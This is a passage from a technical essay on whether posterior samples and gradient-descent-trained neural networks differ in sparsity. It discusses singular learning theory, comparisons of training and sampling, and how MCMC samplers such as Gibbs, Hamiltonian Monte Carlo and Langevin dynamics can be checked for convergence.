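The larger the volume of good settings, the less precisely one needs to specify one of them. Urdshals and colleagues formalize this by proving that, if the model can represent the true distribution, a code can transmit a model and then the data using only about $\lambda\log n$ more than the ideal code length. They also estimate, by a less formal argument, that storing a network with a loss increase of at most $\varepsilon$ takes about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per weight.

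They tested the connection on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights of each training checkpoint to a limited set of values and looked for the fewest values that kept the loss increase below 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the relationship was close to linear ($R^2$ of at least 0.98).

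The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities mostly rise during training and would correlate even without a direct connection. The absolute values also don't match the theory. The estimates are in the hundreds, which by the formula would mean less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per weight even for the smallest model. Urdshals and colleagues list these low values as a problem. The estimates also used $n\beta=30$, so an estimate of 100 implies an average loss 3.3 above that of the trained network. This is well outside the small errors that the theory describes and that the compression test allowed.

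Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly became harder as the estimated coefficient rose, but for the largest model the trend levelled off late in training. The experiment closest to neuron sparsity removed randomly chosen attention heads (groups of weights that move information between positions in a text) and retrained the model for 1,000 steps. The loss curves were so irregular that Urdshals and colleagues didn't compare them with the coefficient. So their evidence is about how precisely a model must store its weights, not how many units it can do without.

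### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) doubts that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. The theory connects $\lambda$ to posterior probability, but it doesn't show that functions with a low $\lambda$ are simple. Whether they are depends on the prior and on how the architecture maps weights to functions, so the explanation needs further assumptions about both.

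A model with a single weight illustrates the gap:

$$f(x)=w^2x+(1-w^2)\,g(x),$$

where $g$ is some very complicated function. At $w=0$ the model computes $g$, and at $w=1$ it computes $x$. If the true function is $g$, the loss rises like $w^4$ near zero, so $\lambda=1/4$. If the true function is $x$, the loss rises quadratically near $w=1$, so $\lambda=1/2$. The complicated function has the lower coefficient only because of how we wrote the model.

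Skalse considers such examples pathological and expects a low $\lambda$ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but he objects that the theory's mathematics doesn't establish this. A commenter under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* accepts that several points still need rigorous treatment, but thinks the theory already explains enough informally. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replies that the post mostly describes a gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently provides. He adds that researchers can still study how the learning coefficient relates to the questions Skalse cares about.

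Dense networks can compute simple functions, so even a proof that low-$\lambda$ functions are simple would not show that sampled networks have few relevant neurons.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different objection, that the theory is exact only in the limit of infinitely many examples. In networks with many weights, its errors at realistic sample sizes can be enormous, possibly exponential in something like the number of parameters. The theory's guarantees also require the singularities to be exact, so that certain weight changes have no effect even with unlimited data. Under the uniform prior above, the switched-off neurons in the bound of Nagayasu and Watanabe gain their advantage only after some $10^{15}$ examples, which shows how much the amount of data can matter.

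## Does gradient descent find sparser networks than sampling?

Results about posterior samples carry over to trained networks only if training and sampling favour roughly the same interpolating networks. The toy model of superposition gave one reason to doubt this, because training could get stuck without representing a feature that practically every posterior sample would represent. If such differences are common, trained networks could be more or less sparse than sampled ones.

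Most comparisons of training and sampling measure accuracy because they are designed to test the volume hypothesis. This is the claim that networks generalise because most of the weight volume that fits the data generalises, regardless of the optimiser. Even if the hypothesis is true, trained and sampled networks may differ in sparsity, since a dense and a sparse network can compute the same function. If it is false, training must be biased towards some kinds of networks that fit the data, but these may or may not be sparse.

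### Early comparisons on small problems

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether training and sampling find the same functions equally often. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. For each experiment, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each one classified every training example correctly, then recorded each network's labels for a fixed set of test inputs. They treated networks that gave the same test labels as the same function. They then compared how often training found each function with an estimate of its posterior probability.

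Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of training reaching a function correlated strongly with the function's posterior probability. This held for several architectures and optimisers, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training usually found the few functions with high posterior probability. They concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, not because of SGD.

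This study is decent evidence about which functions training finds, but weak evidence about sparsity. It estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which assumes random hidden features and so rules out a sparse code. The correlation spans so many orders of magnitude that it would look much the same if training were ten times as likely as sampling to find the best function. The study reports differences smaller than that between optimisers and between batch sizes.

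Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation by running guess and check on two-class problems with at most 32 training examples. They found that sampled and trained networks had similar test errors when their losses, corrected for the size of the weights, were similar. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to how Chiang and colleagues started training.

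In one of their tests, Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the prior and the initial weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, test accuracy averaged 82.8% for sampled networks and 83.6% for trained ones. Initial weights of this size make the outputs so large that the loss is tiny as soon as all labels are right. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stops near the first network it reaches that labels all 16 images correctly. With standard, smaller initial weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The sampled networks did no better than before, because rescaling a layer of such a ReLU network doesn't change any label.

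Peleg and Hein then varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference to sampled networks. Adding layers worsened generalisation similarly for trained and sampled networks. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD finding networks with larger margins, meaning that their decision boundaries lie further from the training examples.

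Large margins are indirectly connected to sparsity. In a ReLU network without biases, maximising the margin relative to the weight norm is the same as minimising the norm at a fixed margin. For two layers, the earlier argument about smallest-norm networks then applies, so with 16 examples at least one smallest-norm network has at most 16 active neurons, however wide it is. But others with the same norm can have many more, and training may stop long before it gets close to any smallest-norm network. Peleg and Hein measured a different kind of margin and did not count active neurons.

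### Low rank in matrix factorisation

There is a proof that gradient descent can find simpler solutions than sampling, but it concerns matrix factorisation, where low rank is the analogue of sparsity. The rank of a matrix is the number of hidden neurons a two-layer linear network needs to compute it. A 5×5 matrix of rank one is a column of five numbers multiplied by a row of five numbers, so it has nine degrees of freedom instead of 25.

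However, low rank is a property of the function the network computes. As in the earlier linear networks, almost every sample under a Gaussian prior still uses all its hidden neurons, even if the matrix has rank one.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied how well one can recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The learner writes its guess as

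$$W = W_D\,\sigma(W_{D-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots),$$

where $D$ is the depth and the inner matrices have $k$ rows and columns. The width $k$ is large enough for $W$ to have any rank. Guess and check uses a fixed tolerance for the training error. The test error comes from measurements at right angles to the training ones, about which a perfect fit by itself gives no information.

Their first theorem covers networks of fixed depth as the width goes to infinity. It assumes an antisymmetric activation function, such as tanh or a linear function, and a standard prior on the weights that keeps the outputs at a constant scale. In this limit, the posterior probability of a low test error approaches its prior probability, so a sampled network is no better than a random one that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

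The proof uses the fact that the entries of $W$ become independent Gaussians in a very wide network. Suppose we know that three entries of a 2×2 matrix are 1. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are proportional, so the fourth entry must also be 1. But if the four entries are independent under the prior, knowing three of them doesn't help us predict the fourth.

Gradient descent can do much better than sampling. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues about two-layer linear networks. It guarantees a low test error at any width, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The theorem requires suitable measurements and extremely small initial weights. Ignoring constants, the variance of these weights must be below $k^{-27/2}$, which is $10^{-27}$ at width $k = 100$. In the theorem about sampling, the prior variance doesn't shrink this way.

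Smaller weights might also help the sampler. If the fourth entry in the 2×2 example is $t$, the smallest possible sum of squared weights in a two-layer linear network is twice

$$\sqrt{3+t^2+2|t-1|}.$$

This root is 2.24 at $t=0$, 2 at $t=1$ and 3 at $t=2$, and its minimum is at $t=1$, the correct value. So if we hold the width fixed and make the prior variance small enough, samples should also concentrate near $t=1$. The theorem therefore proves that gradient descent beats sampling under an ordinary prior, but it doesn't prove this for every Gaussian prior.

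Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem of Alexander and colleagues covers linear networks, Gaussian weights and a true matrix of rank one and norm one. The prior rescales the weights so that their product also has norm one, and the measurements must roughly preserve the length of every matrix of rank two or less. At a fixed width, the posterior probability that the test error exceeds a certain multiple of the training tolerance then falls at least as fast as $1/D$. The proof has three steps:

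1. A product of many random square matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, because each factor stretches some directions more than others and the differences multiply.
2. Two matrices of rank one that agree on all the measurements must be close to each other. A nearly rank-one sample that fits the data is therefore close to the true matrix.
3. The prior probability that a sample fits the data but has a high test error is thus of order $1/D$. The prior probability of fitting the data does not vanish with depth, so the posterior probability of a high test error is also of order $1/D$.

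We can estimate how much depth this takes from a standard formula for products of Gaussian matrices. Each extra layer multiplies the ratio between the two largest singular values (the strengths of the matrix's two strongest components) by an average factor of 2 at width 2, 1.15 at width 5 and 1.005 at width 100. Making the second component a hundred times weaker than the first therefore takes about 7, 33 and 900 layers at those widths. At large widths, the required depth is proportional to the width, which explains why sampling fails in networks that are shallow relative to their width and succeeds in deeper ones.

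Alexander and colleagues used 5×5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, with eight runs per setting. At depth 2, sampled networks got worse as width increased, until they were no better than chance. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh networks, and somewhat less well with leaky ReLUs. At width 5, sampled networks improved as depth increased towards 10, where they did almost as well as gradient descent. With ordinary ReLUs, too many entries of the matrix were zero, and guess and check took too long to find a fit.

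These results are consistent with the narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. Their guarantee for sampling requires more examples as the student gets wider, whereas here the number of measurements stays fixed while the width grows without limit. Alexander and colleagues note that their first theorem assumes a fixed training tolerance, which leaves open whether a much stricter tolerance would make sampling work at a given width. They can rule this out only under stronger assumptions.

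### Sampling with up to 600 training examples

Guess and check is infeasible for more than a few dozen examples, so Pakman and colleagues estimated what it would find without running it. Their networks have weights of −1 or 1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space that flips a few weights at a time and keeps an estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk is more likely to accept a move to a rare combination than to a common one. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimate is accurate. The longest run took 645 hours.

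From the estimate, one can read off the test accuracy that most interpolating networks have. Pakman and colleagues did this for three small convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They compared the result with gradient descent on the same architectures, using a method that adapts it to binary weights. With all the training examples in every step, the test accuracies in per cent were:

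| Data | Network | Sampled, 30 examples | Trained, 30 examples | Sampled, 600 examples | Trained, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

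Training's lead over sampling fell from 21–30 percentage points to 5–14. With small batches, it fell from 17–27 points to 7–12. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate with more data. In their view, this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes for larger training sets and often found that typical interpolating networks did at least as well as trained ones.

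The trend is less clear than this conclusion suggests. Between 300 and 600 examples, the lead grew in four of the twelve comparisons. The lead in percentage points also has to shrink once both methods classify most images correctly. On MNIST, the ratio of the sampled network's error rate to the trained network's rose for all three networks. For the base network, it rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three, for example from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. So it isn't certain that sampling would catch up with training on larger datasets.

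Doubling the width raised the sampled networks' accuracy in five of six cases, by at most 2.4 points, whereas Peleg and Hein saw practically no benefit. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

Binary weights also make this experiment unsuitable for studying sparsity. Every weight is −1 or 1, so none is negligible, and a neuron's outgoing weights can't be zero. A neuron can become irrelevant only if it is never active or if other neurons cancel it. The comparison therefore excludes the most common way for neurons to be unused in a network with ordinary weights.

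### How training can remove neurons or lower the rank

Several features of gradient descent could make trained networks sparser than sampled ones. They differ in how closely sampling can imitate them.

**Gradient noise.** SGD computes each step from a few examples, so its steps are noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics, a standard method for posterior sampling, if this noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size eventually fluctuates around an optimum, and with the right settings this approximates posterior sampling.

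However, the amount of noise depends on the weights. If all the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron without a bias are zero, its gradient is zero on every example, so there is no noise and the weights stay at zero. Near this point, each step roughly multiplies the neuron's weights by a random factor. Suppose, with exaggerated numbers, that the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weights grow on average. But one step of each kind multiplies them by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 steps the typical neuron's weights have shrunk to about 0.5% of their original size. Noise can therefore remove a neuron even if keeping it would give a slightly lower loss.

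Posterior sampling has no such effect, because Langevin dynamics adds noise of the same strength everywhere, which pushes a neuron away from zero again. A silent neuron in a posterior sample usually has small outgoing weights and incoming weights of ordinary size, while a neuron that SGD noise has removed has small incoming and outgoing weights. SGD noise could therefore produce weight sparsity as well as neuron sparsity.

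**Large steps and small batches** both strengthen the noise in gradient descent. Peleg and Hein mention work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which large steps led to low-rank features, and work by Galanti and Poggio on how small batches affect the rank of a network. Even without noise, large steps prevent gradient descent from settling where the loss curves too sharply. For a single linear neuron with weights $a$ and $w$ that must satisfy $aw=1$, the curvature of half the squared error is $a^2+w^2$. The curvature is 2 if both weights are 1, but about 100 if they are 10 and 0.1. Gradient descent is stable only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the step size. With a step size of 0.5, that limit is 4, which rules out the second solution.

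Sampling also favours flat regions because they contain more volume, but this preference is weaker. Under a uniform prior, the band of near-perfect fits around the curve $aw=1$ is only about seven times as wide at the first solution as at the second. Neither effect directly removes neurons. Large steps push the network towards balanced weights, which smallest-norm networks also have.

**Small initial weights.** Training that starts near zero learns the strongest components first. Suppose a two-layer linear network is learning a matrix with two components of strengths 1 and 0.5, and its initial weights line up with them. While a component is far below its target strength $s$, it grows like $e^{2st}$ with training time $t$. If both start at one millionth, the second has reached only about 0.001 when the first approaches full strength, but if both start at 0.01, the second has reached about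 0.1. So when the strongest components are enough to fit the data, training from tiny weights can stop at a low-rank solution before the weaker ones have grown.

A sampler that runs long enough no longer depends on its starting point, so sampling has no direct counterpart to initialisation. The closest equivalent is a prior concentrated on small weights. Like a small initialisation in gradient descent, it favours solutions with a small norm, but the sampler still visits all solutions in proportion to their posterior probability instead of stopping at the first one it finds.

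Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step of gradient descent. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, so sampling can use an exact equivalent, but it treats unused neurons differently. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.001, a weight that doesn't affect the loss shrinks by 0.01% per step and is about 22,000 times smaller after 100,000 steps. Langevin dynamics applies the same pull towards zero but adds noise, and the two balance when the weight's variance equals its prior variance. Weight decay therefore nearly eliminates unused weights that a posterior sample would keep.

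Networks trained with weight decay should thus have sparser weights than samples from the corresponding posterior, at least if they have unused neurons and train for long enough. Whether they use fewer neurons is less clear, because one neuron and several copies of it often tie for the smallest norm penalty. But in the one direct comparison of hidden codes, gradient ascent without noise left van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks less sparse than sampling did. Those runs couldn't benefit from gradient noise, so they don't show how ordinary SGD would compare.

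### Would agreement on small problems survive at scale?

The posterior doesn't depend on training time, so training and sampling could give increasingly different results as networks train for longer, even if they agree on small problems. Random sampling may be a good first approximation to gradient descent, with effects specific to gradient descent building up over many steps. Peleg and Hein's experiments show some of this. After one pass through the data, well-initialised trained networks had margins comparable to those of sampled networks, but with further training their margins became larger.

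One can reply that, in the study by Mingard and colleagues, changing the optimiser, step size or batch size had small effects compared with the enormous differences in posterior probability between functions. Pakman and colleagues also observed a narrowing gap in percentage points, which suggests that more data need not make the agreement worse. But both replies concern only the functions that networks compute. Agreement on functions wouldn't imply agreement on sparsity at any scale, because weight decay can shrink thousands of unused weights without changing any predicted label.

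Small experiments can also overstate how closely training methods agree, because a target that almost any network can learn is unlikely to reveal a difference between them. In an experiment described under *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?*, Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague wanted to train one small tanh network to learn the function of another. Randomly initialised networks were so similar and so smooth that this was very easy, so they had to train the target network on 1,023 random points first.

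Guess and check can't settle this question on a full dataset because it would need too many draws. Even if a random network that fits all the previous images had a 99% chance of fitting the next one, which is a very generous assumption, it would take about $10^{262}$ draws to find a network that fits all 60,000 MNIST training images.

Drawing random weights close to those of a pretrained network is feasible. If many of these nearby settings perform well, training has found a good neighbourhood. But such neighbourhoods may not make up most of the volume that fits the data, and a network drawn from the original prior may not be as sparse as the trained one.

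## How can posterior samples be drawn and checked?

Exact sampling methods work only for tiny networks or small training sets. Methods for larger problems change the weights step by step, and the sparsity of their samples can depend on the starting weights.

### Enumeration

If each weight has only a few allowed values, one can compute the exact posterior by listing all weight settings, keeping those that fit the data and normalising their prior probabilities. A two-layer network with three inputs, four hidden neurons and weights of −1, 0 or 1 has $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, settings. Checking them all at a million per second takes 43 seconds, but with eight hidden neurons it would take 59 years.

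The order of the neurons doesn't affect the function, so one can check a single ordering of each network, which cuts the 59 years to about 18 hours. But one must then count each network as many times as it has distinct orderings. A network with eight different neurons has 40,320 orderings, while one with eight identical neurons has one. Counting every network once would give too much weight to those with many identical neurons, such as all-zero ones, and the posterior would look sparser than it is.

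### Guess and check

Guess and check is also exact, and the number of draws it needs depends on how probable the training labels are under the prior. There are $2^N$ ways to assign two labels to $N$ examples. Their prior probabilities add up to 1, so the average probability is $2^{-N}$. For labels with this probability, the cost is:

| Training examples | Average number of draws | Time at a million draws per second |
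|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | about a million | 1 second |
| 40 | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 13 days |
| 60 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 37,000 years |

Guess and check needs far fewer draws to match simple labels when the prior favours simple functions. The seven-input perceptron from the discussion of simplicity outputs 0 on every input with probability 1/128, so if all 60 training labels are 0, guess and check needs at most 128 draws on average. Complex labels need more draws under such a prior, because the probabilities of all possible labellings must still add up to 1.

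Guess and check can distort a sparsity measurement by limiting which problems are used. If one drops the training sets that have no fit after a fixed number of draws, the remaining ones have unusually simple labels. The posterior also stays fairly close to the prior on problems that guess and check can solve, as the earlier bound on silent neurons showed. Samples that aren't sparse on these problems are therefore little evidence about whether samples would be sparse with larger training sets.

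### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling changes one variable at a time, drawing its new value from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After enough rounds through the variables, the samples come from the posterior, if the sampler can reach every part of it.

A chain that changes one weight at a time may get stuck if the network must always fit the data exactly. In the earlier linear network with one input and ten hidden neurons, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and the ten products $a_iw_i$ must sum to 1. Changing one weight affects at most one product, and any change to a single product breaks the fit. The number of nonzero products therefore never changes, whether the chain starts with one or nine, although the posterior average is 4.2. Redrawing two neurons together solves the problem, because one product can then rise while the other falls.

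Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, avoid the exact constraint by adding a little Gaussian noise to every neuron's weighted sum and activity, and to the output. They treat the noisy values as extra variables. For a two-layer network, each round has four steps:

1. Draw the incoming weights given the inputs and the noisy sums. This is a linear regression, so the distribution is Gaussian.
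2. Draw the noisy activities given the noisy sums, the outgoing weights and the targets, again from a Gaussian.
3. Draw the outgoing weights given the noisy activities and the targets, by another regression.
4. Draw each noisy sum separately, given the incoming weights and the noisy activity.

This sampler has no step size to tune and never rejects a move, but it must store every neuron's values for every training example. Piccioli and colleagues used it on a network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, and on small networks for MNIST.

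The added noise changes the posterior and can affect sparsity. Suppose that all the noise variances equal $\Delta$ and one active ReLU neuron has an outgoing weight of 1. The total noise variance at the output is $3\Delta$. If two copies with outgoing weights of 1/2 replace this neuron, their noise partly averages out and the total falls to $2\Delta$. For noise-free labels, 100 examples on which the neuron is active then favour the two copies by a factor of $1.5^{50}$, or about $6\times10^8$, before including the penalty for aligning the second neuron with the first. This sampler could therefore make networks look more redundant than they are under the usual posterior.

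### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves all the weights at once, as if they were a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is $U(\theta)=-\log P(\theta\mid\text{data})$. It draws a random velocity $v$ and repeats three updates with step size $\alpha$:

$$v\leftarrow v-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla U(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla U(\theta).$$

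Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accepts the new weights at the end of the trajectory with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}})$, where $H=U+\|v\|^2/2$. This corrects for the error from using finite steps. The method needs gradients, so it requires a smooth loss instead of a yes-or-no test of whether the network fits.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer image network for CIFAR-10 and on a text classifier for film reviews. They used 512 specialised processors and up to 100,000 steps per trajectory, and each step required a gradient over the full training set. When they raised the step size from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%.

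A recommended trajectory length for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is $\pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the prior standard deviation. If a weight has no effect on the fit, its posterior is its Gaussian prior, and a trajectory of this length gives it a new value independent of the old one. The initial sizes of unused weights can therefore quickly stop affecting the samples. The number of neurons in use may take much longer to change.

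Izmailov and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth Swish activation function, which improved acceptance. Swish is almost never exactly zero, so their networks can't have completely inactive neurons as ReLU networks can. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that many chains with ReLU got stuck near their random starting weights and predicted worse than a linear model. They attribute this largely to neurons that are inactive at the start. In such a chain, a high count of inactive neurons may come from the starting weights rather than the posterior.

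### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is cheaper per sample because it takes one noisy gradient step at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla\log P(\theta_t\mid\text{data})+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The stochastic gradient version estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Neither version has an acceptance step, so both sample the posterior only approximately.

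For a weight with a Gaussian posterior of standard deviation $s$, sampling with step size $\varepsilon$ gives a variance of $s^2/(1-\varepsilon/4s^2)$. With $\varepsilon=2\times10^{-4}$, this is twice the correct value for $s=0.01$ but almost exactly right for $s=1$. The step size must therefore be small enough for the most tightly constrained weights, which makes unused weights move very slowly. Batch noise also distorts the samples, because it vanishes at a silent neuron and can keep it silent, as in ordinary SGD.

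There is also no general guarantee that these chains converge for neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, which linear networks with two or more layers violate. Plain Langevin steps can diverge on these networks. The paper proposes testing instead whether a sampler correctly describes the neighbourhood of a given solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five stochastic gradient samplers on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the exact local learning coefficients are known. Samplers that adapt each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the plain Langevin sampler.

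But an accurate local sampler can still give the wrong sparsity. Local samplers often include a pull of strength $\gamma$ towards the starting weights. With $\gamma=100$, a weight that doesn't affect the fit stays within about 0.1 of its starting value, however long the chain runs.

### Chains that start at trained networks

To avoid stuck chains, Sommer and colleagues first trained several networks in the usual way and started one chain from each. For networks with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons, these chains gave good predictions after 100 warm-up steps, while the best chains started from random weights needed 10,000.

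Samplers are now run on much larger networks, often from similar starts. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, list results for image networks with 11 to 73 million weights and for 218 million weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model. They argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as training and often predicts better. They concede that nobody can guarantee that such a chain has converged, and good predictions don't show that its sparsity is right.

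Suppose weight decay has reduced an unused weight to zero and its prior is a standard Gaussian. After $t$ Langevin steps, its variance is $1-e^{-\varepsilon t}$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the results are:

| Steps | Standard deviation | Probability of being within 0.1 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Full posterior | 1 | 8% |

After 1,000 steps, most unused weights would still look negligible, so the measured sparsity would be what the optimiser produced. The number of active neurons can stay the same even longer if changing it requires passing through networks that fit badly. The method in *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) raises a similar concern because it perturbs a solution and then minimises the loss again before each new sample, so the optimiser influences every sample, not only the first.

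In *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2025) argue that the local behaviour of samplers isn't inherently a disadvantage. Their later experiments support this for predictions, since the quality of the combined predictions levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains for both a fully connected and a convolutional network. But in the paper on priors and overparametrisation, Kobialka and colleagues note that a single chain is unlikely to change which neurons share which task, and that a complete description of the posterior has to average over all such assignments.

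For sparsity, as with the outliers in ReLU networks, missing some regions matters only if they have different numbers of active neurons from the sampled regions. Even 20 chains could miss such regions if the same optimiser chose all their starting points.

### Why convergence tests on weights mislead

The usual convergence test, $\hat R$, compares the variance of the pooled samples from several chains with the average variance within each chain. Values near 1 mean that the chains agree. This works for parameters with a fixed meaning, but hidden neurons can swap places. If two neurons have outgoing weights around 5 and 0, and two chains place them in opposite orders, the first neuron's outgoing weight is around 5 in one chain and around 0 in the other. With a variance of 1 within each chain, the pooled variance of that weight is 7.25, even though the two chains may describe the same networks.

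A network with 100 hidden neurons has $100!$, or about $10^{158}$, such orderings, so no chain will visit them all. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) shows that this isn't necessary for posterior predictions, because one can compute them from a reference set without symmetric copies. The same should hold for any sparsity measure that ignores the order of the neurons.

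Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights causes a similar problem, because chains can produce the same function while still exploring different weight scales. According to *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023), both kinds of symmetry tend to obscure the posterior over weights. But scale matters when measuring weight sparsity, because it determines which weights fall below a threshold.

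The test can also pass when it shouldn't. If one chain uses 3 of 100 neurons and another uses 6, more than 90 neurons are unused in both, and their weights can have the same distribution in both chains. Sommer and colleagues also found that weights in the middle layers vary more within each chain, which lowers $\hat R$ there, so an average over all weights can wrongly suggest that the whole network has converged. They recommend checking each chain and each layer separately, by splitting a chain into four parts and comparing the parts.

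Izmailov and colleagues also applied $\hat R$ to predictions. On CIFAR-10, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities, although it was very large for some weights. In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Bushnaq objects that agreement on predictions doesn't show that the chains spend the right amount of time in each region of weight space. He suspects that they jump between regions too quickly and so spend too much time in small ones.

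His first point is correct and applies equally to sparsity. His suspicion about jumping is less convincing. With the acceptance step, a chain that moved freely between regions would visit them in the correct proportions, so the greater danger is that it moves between them too rarely. Reordered neurons would also produce large values for some weights, so those values aren't clear evidence either. He also says the sampled networks generalise worse than trained ones, but Izmailov and colleagues report clear gains over standard training, except when the test data differ in kind from the training data.

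### Sparse and dense starting points

A more direct check is to start some chains from sparse networks and others from dense networks that compute the same function, so that only their sparsity differs at first. For example, one can widen a narrow network that fits the data either by adding silent neurons, which keeps it sparse, or by splitting each neuron into many copies, which makes it dense. One then tracks the number of relevant neurons in each chain.

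If both groups of chains settle at about 40 relevant neurons, the starting point probably no longer matters, although all the chains could still have missed another region of the posterior. If one group settles at 10 and the other at 70, neither number nor their average is a reliable estimate.

### The planted-solution test

Piccioli and colleagues devised a stricter test that uses artificial labels:

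1. Choose the training inputs, and draw a teacher's weights from the prior of the network to be sampled.
2. Generate the labels from the teacher, with the same noise that the posterior assumes.
3. Start one chain at the teacher's weights and another at an ordinary starting point.
4. Follow a quantity such as the test error until the second chain fluctuates around the same value as the first.

The test works because drawing the weights first and then the labels gives the same joint distribution as drawing the labels first and then the weights from the posterior. The teacher is therefore an exact posterior sample. This also holds for classification without noise.

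One experiment used a network with 10 hidden ReLU neurons and 2,084 examples. For a chain that started with all weights at zero, $\hat R$ indicated convergence after about 60,000 steps, and the planted test after about 100,000. Two chains started from random weights got stuck at the same test error, well above that of the chain started from the teacher's weights. Their $\hat R$ was close to 1, which wrongly indicated convergence, so only the planted test detected the failure.

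In a planted test for sparsity, the teacher must come from the full prior. A narrow teacher padded with silent neurons fits its own labels, but it isn't a typical posterior sample. Under the ternary prior, a random teacher of width 100 almost never has so few active neurons. A sampler can therefore pass the test on the usual dense teachers and still fail on data from a narrow one, so the chains started from sparse and dense networks are still needed.

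The planted setup also allows a check on averages. If one repeats it with many random teachers and draws a posterior sample for each, the samples together must follow the prior. In the ternary example, one third of the outgoing weights must be zero on average. If a sampler gives one half, it is producing sparsity that isn't in the posterior.

### Effective sample size

Successive samples from a chain resemble each other, so 10,000 samples may contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones. The effective sample size is

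$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{S}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k},$$

where $S$ is the number of samples and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart. If $\rho_k=0.99^k$, 10,000 samples are worth only about 50.

One can avoid the problem of swapped neurons by calculating the effective sample size from the network's outputs on a fixed set of new inputs. But outputs can change quickly while the number of active neurons barely changes, so one also needs the effective sample size of the sparsity measure. Neither figure can show whether the chain has missed a region of the posterior.

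### Temperature

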